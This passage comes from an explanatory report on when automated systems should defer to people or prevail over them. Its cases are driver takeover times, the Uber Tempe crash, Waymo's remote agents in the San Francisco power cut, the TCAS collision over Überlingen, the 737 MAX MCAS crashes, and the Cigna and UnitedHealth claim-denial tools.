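Regulation No. 157 partly allows for this. When the driver takes over, the car may reduce its steering support gradually so that the driver can get used to steering again, and emergency braking stays on. But the support is optional, and the regulation doesn't require the car to check how well the driver is steering before withdrawing it. To find out whether ten seconds is enough, a researcher would have to keep measuring after the handover until the driver's steering and mirror checks were back to normal.

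### Allowing for the slow driver

Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, studied non-urgent handovers. Eureka's *Takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety* reports that they observed 26 people aged 20 to 52 driving a simulator at 70 mph. The quickest takeover took 1.9 seconds, in which the car would have travelled 59 metres, and the slowest took 25.7 seconds, or about 800 metres. Drivers who had another task took longer, and their times varied more.

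The researchers concluded, according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), that designers should look at the range of times and not just the average. A rule that gives everyone the average time fails about half of them. In this invented example, half of all drivers take over within 4 seconds, but a few take much longer:

| Time allowed | Distance at 130 km/h | Drivers too slow, out of 1,000 |
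|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds | 144 m | 500 |
| 7 seconds | 253 m | 175 |
| 10 seconds | 361 m | 63 |
| 15 seconds | 542 m | 14 |

The real benefit of a longer limit would probably be smaller, because some drivers would use the extra time to finish what they were doing. The escalating warning is meant to prevent that.

Slow drivers also matter more than the pooled averages suggest. *Transition from automated to manual driving* (Martens and Zhang, 2020), by two of the researchers behind the pooled study, points out that individual drivers may have taken much longer than the averages, and that collisions are outliers. Zhang and colleagues also found that takeover times usually varied more when the average was longer. If using a phone doubled the average takeover time from 3 to 6 seconds and the standard deviation from 2 to 4, a driver two standard deviations slower than average would need 14 seconds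 instead of 7. With a limit of 10 seconds, that driver would be four seconds late, even though the average driver would still have four seconds to spare.

No practical limit can give every driver enough time, so the stopping manoeuvre matters as much as the ten seconds. It protects a driver who has fainted, for whom no warning would be long enough. But a stationary car in a motorway lane endangers the people behind it. In the example, 63 of every 1,000 requests would end with the car stopped in its lane if it can't change lanes. A regulator could therefore ask makers to report how many of their requests end in a stop, and where the cars stop.

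### The Tempe crash: a monitor without a warning

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted the Volvo SUV with its own automated driving system and employed an operator to sit behind the wheel and catch the system's mistakes. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

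| Seconds before impact | The system | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not detected the woman | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects her by radar and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle outside the car's path | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Detects an unknown object partly in its lane and plans to steer around it | Still looking down |
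| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency but holds back the brakes for one second, without an alert | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gentle slowdown | Eyes on the road |
| 0.02 | Gives up control | Starts to steer |

The car hit her at 39 mph. The system had detected her in plenty of time, but each time it reclassified her, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it couldn't determine that she was crossing. Its designers also hadn't accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and the company's operators said they routinely encountered such pedestrians.

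Uber's engineers added the one-second delay deliberately because they worried that the system would brake violently for hazards that weren't there. The delay gave the system time to check and the operator time to take over, but the operator got no alert when it began. If the system's maximum braking couldn't prevent a collision, the system didn't use that braking to make the collision less severe.

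An immediate alert, 1.2 seconds before impact, would hardly have helped. Even someone who reacted as quickly as the drivers who braked for the red stop sign would have had only a third of a second left for braking. The operator's time to react had started earlier, when the woman came into view, but the operator could use it only by watching the road.

The operator's phone had been streaming a television show for the whole trip. The NTSB found that while the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone. In the three minutes before the crash, she looked down 23 times. An attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to respond and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

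The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause of the crash, and Uber's weak safety culture as a contributing cause. Uber had grounds to blame her, since its rules banned phones and its training covered jaywalkers. But Uber already knew that some operators used their phones, because its occasional checks of in-car video had caught 18 of them in less than a year. It usually made these checks after a report about an operator. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had looked at this operator's videos before the crash.

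Uber had also removed other protections. About five months earlier, it had cut the crew from two people to one, which left the remaining operator with more to do and nobody beside her to notice the phone. It had also disabled Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking whenever its own system was driving, because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated the crash 20 times with its system on. The car avoided the pedestrian in 17 simulations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed perfect sensors, so the real result might have been worse, but they suggest that an ordinary safety feature would have been a better backup than the operator was.

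The case shows how a human check can seem stronger than it is. The operator had completed the same loop 73 times in automated mode, and watching closely would have made no difference on most of those trips. According to the NTSB, research consistently shows that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures. A stricter phone policy would remove one distraction but wouldn't make monitoring any easier.

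Uber later changed both the car and how people supervised it. The system now braked in an emergency even if braking could only soften the impact, and Volvo's safety features stayed on. Uber put a second operator back in the car, and a camera raised an alert if the driver looked away for several seconds. Uber also limited its tests to 25 mph. At that speed a car covers 11 metres a second instead of 20, so the driver has more time to react over the same distance.

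Regulation No. 157 assigns emergencies the opposite way. Because the driver is expected to look away, the system handles sudden dangers and the driver handles slower ones. The regulation also applies only to roads where pedestrians may not walk, which avoids the hardest part of the Tempe crash, a pedestrian in the road. Its ten-second handover is therefore no evidence that a similar one would work on a city street.

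### Robotaxis that stop and send a question

A robotaxi has nobody behind the wheel to take over. If the software's confidence is low, it can stop the car and send a question to a person in an office, who then has minutes to decide instead of seconds. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety quoted by Fortune (2025), says companies generally program their cars this way.

Waymo calls its remote staff "fleet response" agents. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) describes them as answering queries from the car's software. An agent sees live and recorded camera views and a 3D map of what the sensors detect, according to TechYes' *Waymo san francisco power outage*. In a "confirmation check", the agent decides only whether the software's next planned action is right, and the software does the driving. Other companies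 let their remote staff control the car to varying degrees.

The arrangement resembles deferral in medicine, but a delay can put more people at risk. A delay in reading a scan can harm only the patient, whereas a car waiting for an answer may be stopped in a junction, where it can endanger other road users.

On 20 December 2025, a power failure put out traffic lights across San Francisco. It affected up to 130,000 customers, according to Bloomberg's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025), and videos showed Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

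The software already treated a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes requested a confirmation check first, and these requests came in a spike. The agents fell behind, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

At a later hearing reported by SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, officials said that at least three Waymo cars had directly hindered emergency services. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires. Waymo apologised and acknowledged that the surge had also slowed its answers on the hotline for police and fire crews.

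### How many agents a fleet needs

TechYes reported that it could find no figure for how many agents Waymo had on duty at the time of the power cut. This calculation therefore uses an invented fleet of 1,000 cars, in which an agent needs one minute to answer a question.

On a normal day, each car drives for two hours between questions. That keeps about 8 agents busy at any time, so a company might employ 10 or 20 per shift to be safe. Suppose that during a power cut each car reaches a dark signal every three minutes and sends a question at one in four of these signals. Each car then drives only 12 minutes between questions, which keeps about 77 agents busy.

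If the company has only 20 agents, they can answer 20 questions a minute. Each answer keeps a car moving for 12 minutes, so about 20 × 12 = 240 cars are driving at any time and the other 760 are standing still. More generally, if *c* agents each need *s* minutes per question and a car drives for *T* minutes between questions, the agents can keep at most *c·T/s* cars driving.

The last column covers a more extreme case, in which every car sends a question at the same moment.

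| Agents on duty | Cars standing still during the power cut | Time until the last car has an answer, if all ask at once |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 880 | 100 minutes |
| 20 | 760 | 50 minutes |
| 50 | 400 | 20 minutes |
| 100 | about 77 | 10 minutes |
| 500 | about 77 | 2 minutes |

With 20 agents, a typical car would drive for 12 minutes and then stand still for 38. To answer every car within two minutes, a company would need 500 agents, or one for every two cars. Almost all of them would be idle on an ordinary day, so robotaxi businesses are unlikely to pay for that many.

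Planning for the average hour fails, as planning for the average driver does, because it ignores variation. If each of Waymo's 7,000 crossings had needed a one-minute check, 12 agents could have handled them all in about ten hours, provided the requests arrived evenly, but demand is uneven during a power cut.

A company can also reduce the number of cars that might send a question. In the example, 20 agents can support about 260 cars without a queue, 240 of them driving and 20 receiving an answer. If the company parked the other 740 at the start of the power cut, passengers would have as many moving cars as if it had parked none, and the 740 would be at the kerb or in a depot instead of in the junctions. Koopman called the incident an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software, which points towards this approach. Waymo did eventually return cars to depots or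 pull them over, and doing so sooner would leave fewer cars waiting in the road.

Better software could reduce the number of questions cars send to staff. Waymo promised to improve how its software handles power cuts, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025). If the cars in the example sent a question at one dark traffic light in 40 instead of one in four, the workload would return to normal without extra staff.

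Whether dropping the checks is safe depends on how often the agents' answers prevented a mistake. If they nearly always confirmed the software's plan, the checks mostly added delay. If they sometimes stopped a car from pulling out in front of a bus, dropping the checks would reduce congestion but cause more crashes. Waymo could find out by comparing the software's planned moves with the agents' answers.

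Under the earlier rule for deferral, the threshold for asking a person rises with the burden of delay, so cars would ask fewer questions when the queue is long. For the CT reviewer, the threshold was a 4.8% chance of error. If a surge made the delay ten times as burdensome, the threshold would rise to about 19%. A fixed threshold therefore produces too many questions when agents have the least time to answer them. But with a higher threshold, the cars would take more chances at junctions that are already chaotic.

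The sum treats the cars as independent, but some robotaxis were blocking others, according to a legal commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. An agent who answers questions in order of arrival may release a car that still can't move because the car in front is waiting for an answer. Agents would need to see the whole junction and start with the car that frees the most others, or with the one blocking the ambulance.

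The power cut also disrupted mobile phone networks, as Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports. A car without a connection can't send its question, however many agents are on duty. Axios raises the possibility of hundreds of frozen robotaxis during an earthquake, flood or fire. In such a disaster, the car needs something like the minimum risk manoeuvre to get out of the traffic without help, because stopping where it is could block fire engines.

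Missy Cummings, who directs a research centre at George Mason University, told Insurance Journal that the episode shows a need to regulate how robotaxi companies use remote staff. Waymo had passed an outside audit of its remote assistance only a month earlier. The audit made a general comparison with the industry's best practice, which evidently doesn't guarantee enough capacity for a surge. A more useful rule would require the company to rehearse a power cut with the agents actually on shift, disconnect some of the cars, and measure the longest time any car blocks the road.

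## Aircraft: when the machine's instruction should prevail

An airliner in flight can't stop and wait for an answer as a robotaxi can, so aviation has had to settle who prevails when a person and a machine disagree, often only after an accident. The aircraft systems described here follow fixed rules, as most defibrillators do. They are still useful cases because flight recorders let investigators reconstruct a disagreement almost to the second, which is rarely possible in a hospital.

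### Two instructions over Überlingen

TCAS, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, is an onboard device that tracks nearby aircraft by their radio signals. At cruising height, it gives a warning ("traffic, traffic") about 48 seconds before another aircraft would come too close. At about 35 seconds, it instructs the crew to climb or descend. If both aircraft carry TCAS, their computers coordinate so that one crew gets "climb" and the other "descend". The device can't move the aircraft itself, so a pilot has to switch off the autopilot and start the manoeuvre within five seconds.

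On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner carrying 69 people and a Boeing 757 cargo plane with a crew of two were flying at 36,000 feet on crossing routes over southern Germany. The Zurich centre was controlling both. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from Germany's air accident investigation bureau, the BFU, describes how the centre's other safeguards had already failed.

One controller was covering two workstations while his colleague rested, a practice managers had tolerated for years. Maintenance on the radar system had disabled the on-screen conflict alert, and nobody had told the controller. The direct telephone lines were also off. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the conflict two minutes before the collision and tried eleven times to ring Zurich. The Zurich controller was busy with a delayed Airbus on another frequency. He told the Tupolev to descend a minute too late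 to keep the two aircraft properly apart.

| Seconds before the collision | Controller and Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic |
| 43 | Controller starts telling the crew to descend | Still level, with the copilot out of his seat |
| 36 | Pilot starts to descend just as TCAS gives "climb" | TCAS gives "descend" |
| 34 | Descending | Captain switches off the autopilot and starts to descend |
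| 33 | Copilot says that TCAS wants a climb; instructor answers, "He is guiding us down" | Descending |
| 29 | Controller repeats his instruction and the instructor acknowledges it | Descending |
| 22 | Descending at about 1,900 feet per minute | TCAS gives "increase descent" |
| 13 | Controller misses the Boeing's message | Crew report a "TCAS descent" |
| 8 | TCAS gives "increase climb"; the copilot points this out again | Descending at about 2,400 feet per minute |
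| 2 | Still descending | Captain pushes the control column fully forward |
| 1 | Pilot pulls back hard | Still descending |

The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, and all 71 people died.

The Tupolev crew had reasons to trust the controller. They had already begun to descend when TCAS told them to climb, and the controller then repeated his instruction to descend. Their flight manual called air traffic control the most important means of avoiding a collision, though it also prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS instruction. The international rules were no clearer. One document warned pilots never to manoeuvre against TCAS, while another left them their "best judgement and full authority". The crew had studied TCAS but had never practised with it in a simulator.

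The pilots also couldn't settle the matter by looking out of the window. The Tupolev's commander had seen the Boeing before the first warning, but on a dark night nobody can judge another aircraft's height or path from its lights. The navigator said the Boeing was going to pass beneath them, but both aircraft were descending.

### Why both crews must obey the machine

Simulations by Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, showed that the aircraft would have passed safely if both crews had followed TCAS. BFU also concluded that the controller's late instruction would have prevented the collision if TCAS had not intervened, because the Boeing would have stayed level while the Tupolev descended. The aircraft collided because the Tupolev's crew followed the controller while the Boeing's crew followed TCAS.

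A rough sum shows how much depends on the other crew. Suppose two aircraft are at the same height when TCAS gives its instructions, 35 seconds before they meet. A crew that obeys takes 5 seconds to react and then climbs or descends at the required 1,500 feet per minute, which moves the aircraft 750 feet in the remaining 30 seconds. (The sum ignores the time the aircraft needs to reach that rate.)

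| What the crews do | Vertical distance when they meet |
|---|---|
| Both obey | 1,500 feet |
| One obeys, the other stays level | 750 feet |
| One obeys, the other does the opposite | 0 feet |

A crew that ignores a TCAS instruction loses half the separation that the two aircraft's coordinated manoeuvres would have created, and a crew that does the opposite of the instruction loses all of it. A radiologist's wrong override harms one patient, but a pilot who overrides TCAS also makes another crew's manoeuvre less effective, and that crew is relying on the instruction being followed and may not know that it hasn't been.

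Three months after the collision, BFU asked the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN body that sets aviation standards, to require pilots to follow TCAS even if a controller says otherwise. In 2004 BFU recommended more precisely that pilots should respond immediately, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft, and should never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. International rules now give TCAS this priority, which leaves pilots a limited override. A pilot who receives a TCAS instruction to climb may decline if climbing would be dangerous, but still may not descend.

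The better argument for letting the machine prevail is that the controller has older information and passes it on more slowly. Coordination alone isn't enough of a reason, since crews could also coordinate by always obeying the controller. TCAS recalculates every second and reaches both crews at once. The Zurich radar picture updated only every 12 seconds, and it didn't clearly show the Boeing's descent until 8 seconds before the collision. The controller also had to speak to each crew in turn over a shared radio channel. He told the Tupolev crew that the other aircraft was ahead to their right, when it was to their left.

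TCAS also intervenes only when the controller's separation has already failed or is about to. BFU accepts that the final decision should in principle belong to the pilot, but points out that the pilot has no better basis for it than TCAS does. This argument applies to the seconds in which TCAS intervenes, not to machines in general. It would be weaker if, for example, the other aircraft were transmitting a false altitude, because TCAS relies on that transmission.

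TCAS also had a weakness. Its designers had planned for disobedience by letting it reverse its instructions if the first ones weren't working, but only if the aircraft were more than 100 feet apart in height. The Tupolev and the Boeing descended at almost the same rate and stayed within 100 feet of each other in height, so the Boeing crew never got an instruction to climb. Engineers had already developed a modification that would have produced a reversal in time, according to Eurocontrol's analysis.

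A clear rule doesn't guarantee obedience either. In a near miss close to Bern in 2011, one crew followed TCAS at first and then switched to the controller's instructions, according to a news summary of the Swiss investigation reproduced in a forum post by Squawk7777 (2013). The aircraft came within 50 feet of each other vertically and about 1.1 kilometres horizontally. A controller who doesn't know about a TCAS instruction may contradict it. After Überlingen, BFU recommended sending these instructions automatically to the controller's screen, because the Boeing crew had reported theirs by radio 23 seconds after receiving it and the controller never heard the report.

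**ACAS X**, the successor to TCAS, chooses instructions differently. Engineers wrote the logic of TCAS as a set of rules. For ACAS X, they specify how aircraft are likely to move and how bad a collision is compared with a needless alert. A computer then works out in advance which instruction has the best expected outcome in each situation, and the aircraft carries the results as a table. The earlier calculation for deferral weighs outcomes in a similar way. A better table should mean fewer needless alerts, which gives crews less reason to doubt the real ones. But on an airliner, ACAS X still depends as much as TCAS does on the pilot following the instruction.

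### A fighter jet that pulls up by itself

TCAS can't help a pilot who is unable to respond. Fighter pilots can faint in a tight turn, when blood drains from the head, or lose track of which way is up. The F-16 therefore has an automatic ground-collision avoidance system, which continually compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. At the last moment when the aircraft can still be saved, the system takes control, rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up, and then returns control to the pilot.

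Acting so late reduces false alarms, which also worried Uber's engineers. Fighter pilots fly close to the ground on purpose, and a system that pulled up early would constantly interrupt them. A pilot who intended to pull up would already have done so by the last possible moment, so waiting until then helps to separate real emergencies from deliberate low flying. A delay similarly lets an implanted defibrillator leave alone a fast heartbeat that stops by itself.

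The US Air Force credits the system with saving several pilots, including a trainee who had fainted. These rescues are good evidence that the system works in an emergency, but a full assessment would also count needless pull-ups and the crashes it failed to prevent. The system relies on an accurate position and map, and it can't avoid an obstacle that isn't on the map.

The pilot, if conscious, can override the system to stop a mistaken pull-up. The system also takes control for only a few seconds, so a pilot who disagrees with it soon has the aircraft back.

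### The Boeing 737 MAX: software that kept repeating its mistake

Boeing gave its 737 MAX a system called MCAS because the aircraft's new engines tended to push the nose up in some conditions. When a sensor showed the nose too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS tilted the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail, to push the nose down. It did this while a pilot was flying by hand and relied on only one of the aircraft's two sensors at a time.

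On 29 October 2018, the left sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. MCAS pushed the nose down, and the pilots used switches on the control wheel to bring it back up. In the last phase of the flight, this happened more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew didn't fully counter the last few, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea with 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after a similar fault, killing 157 people.

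The pilots could override MCAS, but it started again five seconds after they released the switches if the sensor still gave a high reading, so they could end up fighting the same error over and over. To stop it for good, they had to recognise the problem and use a separate pair of cutout switches. Unlike the fighter jet's system, which hands control back once the danger has passed, MCAS kept responding to a danger that didn't exist.

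On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, another crew had faced the same faulty reading. After several nose-down movements, the captain turned the system off with the cutout switches. When he turned it on again, the problem returned almost at once, so he switched it off for the rest of the flight. Of the three crews that faced the fault, only this one landed safely. That is a poor record for a safeguard that was supposed to work every time, although one could argue that this flight shows a competent crew had enough power to save the aircraft.

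The Ethiopian crew also seem to have used the cutout switches, but the aircraft was still out of balance, so the pilots had to keep pulling on the control column to stay level. The recorded data suggest that the switches were on again about half a minute before the crash, and MCAS pushed the nose down once more. Four months earlier, after the Lion Air crash, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had issued a written procedure telling pilots to leave the switches off for the rest of the flight in such a case, but this procedure had not made the aircraft easy to fly.

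### What the certification assumed about pilots

The NTSB, the US safety board, published *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* in September 2019, while it was still helping with both crash investigations. The report examined how Boeing had judged the danger of MCAS activating by mistake. Boeing assumed pilots would readily recognise the stabiliser's movement, take "immediate action" to counter it, and follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser. FAA guidance allowed such assumptions, and Boeing used them for all its aircraft.

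On that basis, Boeing classed the hazard as "major", two steps below "catastrophic". The classification determines how strict the design's safety requirements are, so optimism about the pilots led to weaker protection in the aircraft.

Boeing tested pilots in a simulator, but it made the stabiliser move without simulating the sensor fault that caused the movement. In the real flights, the same fault also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the speed and altitude readings on the two sides of the cockpit differed. The crews therefore had to identify the stabiliser problem among several others, which the test pilots had not had to do.

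The NTSB found that none of the three crews, including the one that landed safely, responded as Boeing had assumed. It concluded that the safety assessment had not adequately considered how multiple alerts could affect pilots. The board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, described a gap between the assumptions and what the crews had experienced, the Flight Safety Foundation reported.

The word "immediate" is also a weak standard because it sets no time limit. TCAS allows pilots five seconds to respond, and an airline can measure their response times in a simulator, as researchers have done with drivers' takeover times. A manufacturer that relies on a pilot as a safeguard could report what percentage of pilots respond correctly in the time available, with every alarm the fault would cause sounding at once.

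Among its seven recommendations to the FAA, the board called for manufacturers to account for all the alerts that can accompany a failure, for better methods of testing assumptions about pilots, and for cockpit systems that show pilots which action to take first. Such a display would reduce the pilots' work, but if it misidentified the faulty sensor, it could give them false confidence in the wrong procedure.

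The case for obeying TCAS doesn't apply to MCAS. No other crew's safety depended on letting MCAS act, and better information was available, since the aircraft's second sensor contradicted the first. Boeing later developed a software update with additional layers of protection. Comparing the two sensors and leaving the decision to the pilot when their readings differ would be a simple form of deferral.

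### Who should decide during take-off

Toshiyuki Inagaki, who studies how people and machines share control, analysed a case in which the right choice between human and machine authority can change within seconds. An aircraft is accelerating along the runway when an alarm signals an engine failure. Up to a certain decision speed, the crew can still stop before the end of the runway, but beyond it they have to take off with the remaining engine. If the alarm sounds just below that speed, a pilot who pauses to check it may start to brake too late. In Inagaki's analysis, whether the pilot or the machine should have authority depends on how reliable the alarm is and how much time is left.

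A simple version with invented figures shows why. In it, a needless stop counts as a harm of 1 and a badly handled engine failure as a harm of 10. If the machine has authority, it stops the aircraft in time for every alarm, real or false. A pilot with four seconds to decide mishandles 5% of real failures and stops needlessly for 5% of false alarms. With one second, the pilot mishandles 40% of real failures and stops needlessly for 10% of false alarms. The table gives the total harm for every 100 alarms.

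| Real failures per 100 alarms | Machine decides | Pilot decides, 4 seconds left | Pilot decides, 1 second left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 5 | 48 | 381 |
| 50 | 50 | 28 | 205 |
| 5 | 95 | 7 | 30 |

The machine should decide if its alarm is very reliable, even when the pilot has four seconds, and the pilot should decide if the alarm is very unreliable, even in a hurry. When the alarm's reliability is between these extremes, the pilot does better with four seconds and the machine does better with one. A rule that always favoured one of them would then be wrong for part of the same take-off.

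This is the earlier condition for a worthwhile check, with the pilot as the reviewer. The machine's errors are the false alarms, and the pilot spoils a right answer by failing to stop for a real failure. Let *q* be the share of alarms that are real, *m* the share of real failures that the pilot mishandles, and *f* the share of false alarms for which the pilot stops. The machine should have authority if

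10·*q·m* > (1 − *q*)(1 − *f*)

The less time is left, the less reliable a machine has to be before it should have control. With four seconds left, the machine does better than a human once about 66% of alarms are real, but with one second left, 18% is enough.

Real pilots also have evidence that the example leaves out, such as a bang or a pull to one side, which may help them recognise a real failure faster. The figure of 10 is a choice, and a regulator that considered a mishandled failure 100 times as bad as a needless stop would hand over authority much sooner. A machine that shares authority must make clear who holds it, because a pilot who believes the machine will brake may not brake.

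The 737 MAX also shows that extra time helps pilots only if they can work out what is wrong. The sensor's alarm was false and the three crews had minutes rather than seconds to respond, but two of them lost control.

### Flying with fewer people

If machines make some decisions better than pilots do, airliners might need fewer pilots, and one proposal is to leave a single pilot at the controls during the cruise. The Überlingen collision provides some evidence for and against this. The Boeing's captain was alone at the controls when TCAS gave its instruction, because the copilot had gone to the lavatory. He responded within about two seconds, so one person was enough to follow a clear instruction from a machine.

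Having five people in the Tupolev's cockpit did not prevent the collision. The copilot, who had no official role on that flight, twice pointed out that TCAS was telling them to climb. BFU's transcript of the last minute shows that he had little time to persuade anyone before the controller's second instruction cut the discussion short. A colleague can catch a mistake only if the crew know beforehand which instruction has priority.

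A single pilot would have nobody to raise the objection. That matters less for TCAS, where the right response is now fixed, than for a fault like the one on the 737 MAX, where one person has to fly the aircraft while another works out what is wrong. On the Lion Air flight that crashed, the first officer was also asking a controller to confirm the aircraft's altitude and speed. Before removing a pilot, an airline would need to show that one person can do all of this while the alarms are sounding.

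## Insurance refusals: a human check for one kind of decision

When an American health insurer wrongly refuses to pay for a treatment, the insurer saves money and the patient bears the harm. Some lawmakers and agencies have therefore adopted rules under which software may approve care by itself but only a clinician may refuse it.

Insurers decide whether to cover a treatment at two main points. In prior authorisation, a doctor asks the insurer to approve a treatment before giving it. In claim review, the insurer examines the bill afterwards. At either point, the insurer may refuse because the plan excludes the service or because it considers the service not "medically necessary", which is a medical judgement. ProPublica reported in 2023 that many states require a company doctor, called a medical director, to review a claim before the insurer refuses it for medical reasons.

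### Why check refusals and not approvals

If an insurer wrongly approves care, it pays for treatment the patient didn't need. It has a good reason to look for these errors even if no law requires it to, and it can do so later by sampling. A wrong refusal can leave the patient with the bill or without treatment, and a patient who goes three months without treatment can't get that time back.

The one-sided check also saves time. Suppose software sorts 1,000 requests, approves 850 and proposes to refuse 150. Of these, 40 approvals and 30 refusals are wrong. A clinician needs ten minutes per case, corrects 60% of the errors and, for simplicity, spoils no right answers. (All the figures are invented.)

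| What the clinician checks | Hours | Wrong approvals left | Wrong refusals left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 40 | 30 |
| Refusals only | 25 | 40 | 12 |
| Everything | 167 | 16 | 12 |

Checking the refusals corrects one error every 83 minutes. Checking the approvals as well corrects one more error every six hours, and those errors mostly cost money.

Usually, a wrong approval just costs the insurer money, but it can also hurt the patient, as when a needless knee operation causes an infection. The insurer doesn't always pay, either, because many large employers fund their own health plans and hire an insurer to run them. Brewer (2026), in *Employers Say United Health Double Dealt With Claims*, reports that several such employers accuse UnitedHealth of approving bogus claims and collecting undisclosed fees on them. Where the insurer earns money by approving claims, somebody else should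 check a sample of the approvals.

### PxDx: 1.2 seconds per refusal

Cigna, one of the largest American insurers, built a system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". The software compares each test or procedure on a bill with a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna accepts it. If the patient's diagnosis isn't on the list, the claim goes to a medical director for refusal. Former Cigna doctors told ProPublica, which investigated with The Capitol Forum, that they signed these refusals in batches without opening the patient's file. One said that signing 50 took about ten seconds.

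According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors refused over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor refused 121,000 claims in the same period, which would have taken about 40 hours at the average speed. At five minutes each, the 300,000 refusals would have taken 25,000 hours, or full-time work for about 74 doctors over the two months.

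On these figures, the doctors' review existed in name only. The missing patient file may matter more than the lack of time, because a doctor who spent ten minutes on the same mismatch of codes without the file would still have no more information about the case than the software had.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said the system was meant to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and that it was "incorrect" to say that PxDx let doctors reject claims without examining them. It also pointed out that these reviews don't deny anyone care, because they happen after the patient has been treated or tested. That is a fair distinction, since a bill is less dangerous than a missed treatment, but a patient who has had to pay $350 for a blood test may skip the next one.

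Cigna built the system to save money. Former executives said that an ordinary refusal, which involves a nurse and a medical director, can cost a few hundred dollars to process, so it was cheaper just to pay small claims. In 2014, Cigna considered adding to the list a nerve test that it had been paying for without review. It expected to refuse 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per refusal. If each refusal had needed a $200 review, refusing would have lost money. Requiring real review therefore protects patients with small claims even if the reviewers are mediocre, because approving those claims will often be cheaper for the insurer.

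Even a real review by the insurer's own doctor can fail. The patient with the $350 bill, a physician, had taken a vitamin D test that confirmed a deficiency. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, which he could hardly have documented without a test. An outside reviewer overturned the refusal seven months after the test. Cigna had estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx refusal. In October 2026, patients suing over the system asked a California federal court to let them represent a class of 3 million, according to *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026).

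### nH Predict: a forecast or a decision?

nH Predict estimates how many days of care a patient will need after leaving hospital, whereas PxDx gave a yes or no. It compares each patient with about six million others in a database. The tool belongs to naviHealth, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth, which used it for members of its Medicare Advantage plans. These plans are private alternatives to traditional Medicare, the federal insurance for people over 65 and some younger people with disabilities.

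The families of two dead members sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, a post in a newsletter critical of insurers, describes the lead case. Gene Lokken, aged 91, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth stopped paying for his rehabilitation after about 19 days, and his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died. The families allege that UnitedHealth let nH Predict override doctors. According to the post, internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted length, and staff who missed it risked discipline.

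UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions. A spokesperson for its subsidiary Optum, quoted in Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, called it "a guide" for telling providers and families what care a patient may need, and said coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the plan's terms.

Both accounts could be partly true. A medical director may sign every refusal while the people who prepare the case work towards the predicted date. A 1% margin on a 20-day forecast is about five hours, so if managers enforced that target, the forecast almost entirely determined the decision. A rule that only stops software from refusing care might not cover this.

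The surviving legal claims also depend on who made the decisions. The judge threw out several claims because federal law displaced them, but let the families argue breach of contract, since UnitedHealth's plan documents said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. In March 2026, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) required UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how the tool works, whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions, and how the company rewarded and disciplined the coordinators who recommend care. UnitedHealth may withhold the source code and underlying data, but the staff incentives are probably better evidence of who decided than the code.

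No court has yet ruled on whether nH Predict made the decisions. Under *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026), the families have until 31 December 2026 to ask for a class action, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. In *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion for Leave* (2026), the families also claim that members overpaid for their plans because they didn't get the review they had been promised. That theory would cover members whose care UnitedHealth never cut short.

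### Why reversed appeals don't give the error rate

The complaint in the nH Predict lawsuit alleges that patients who appealed won about 90% of the time, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Many articles about the lawsuit report the 90% figure as nH Predict's error rate.

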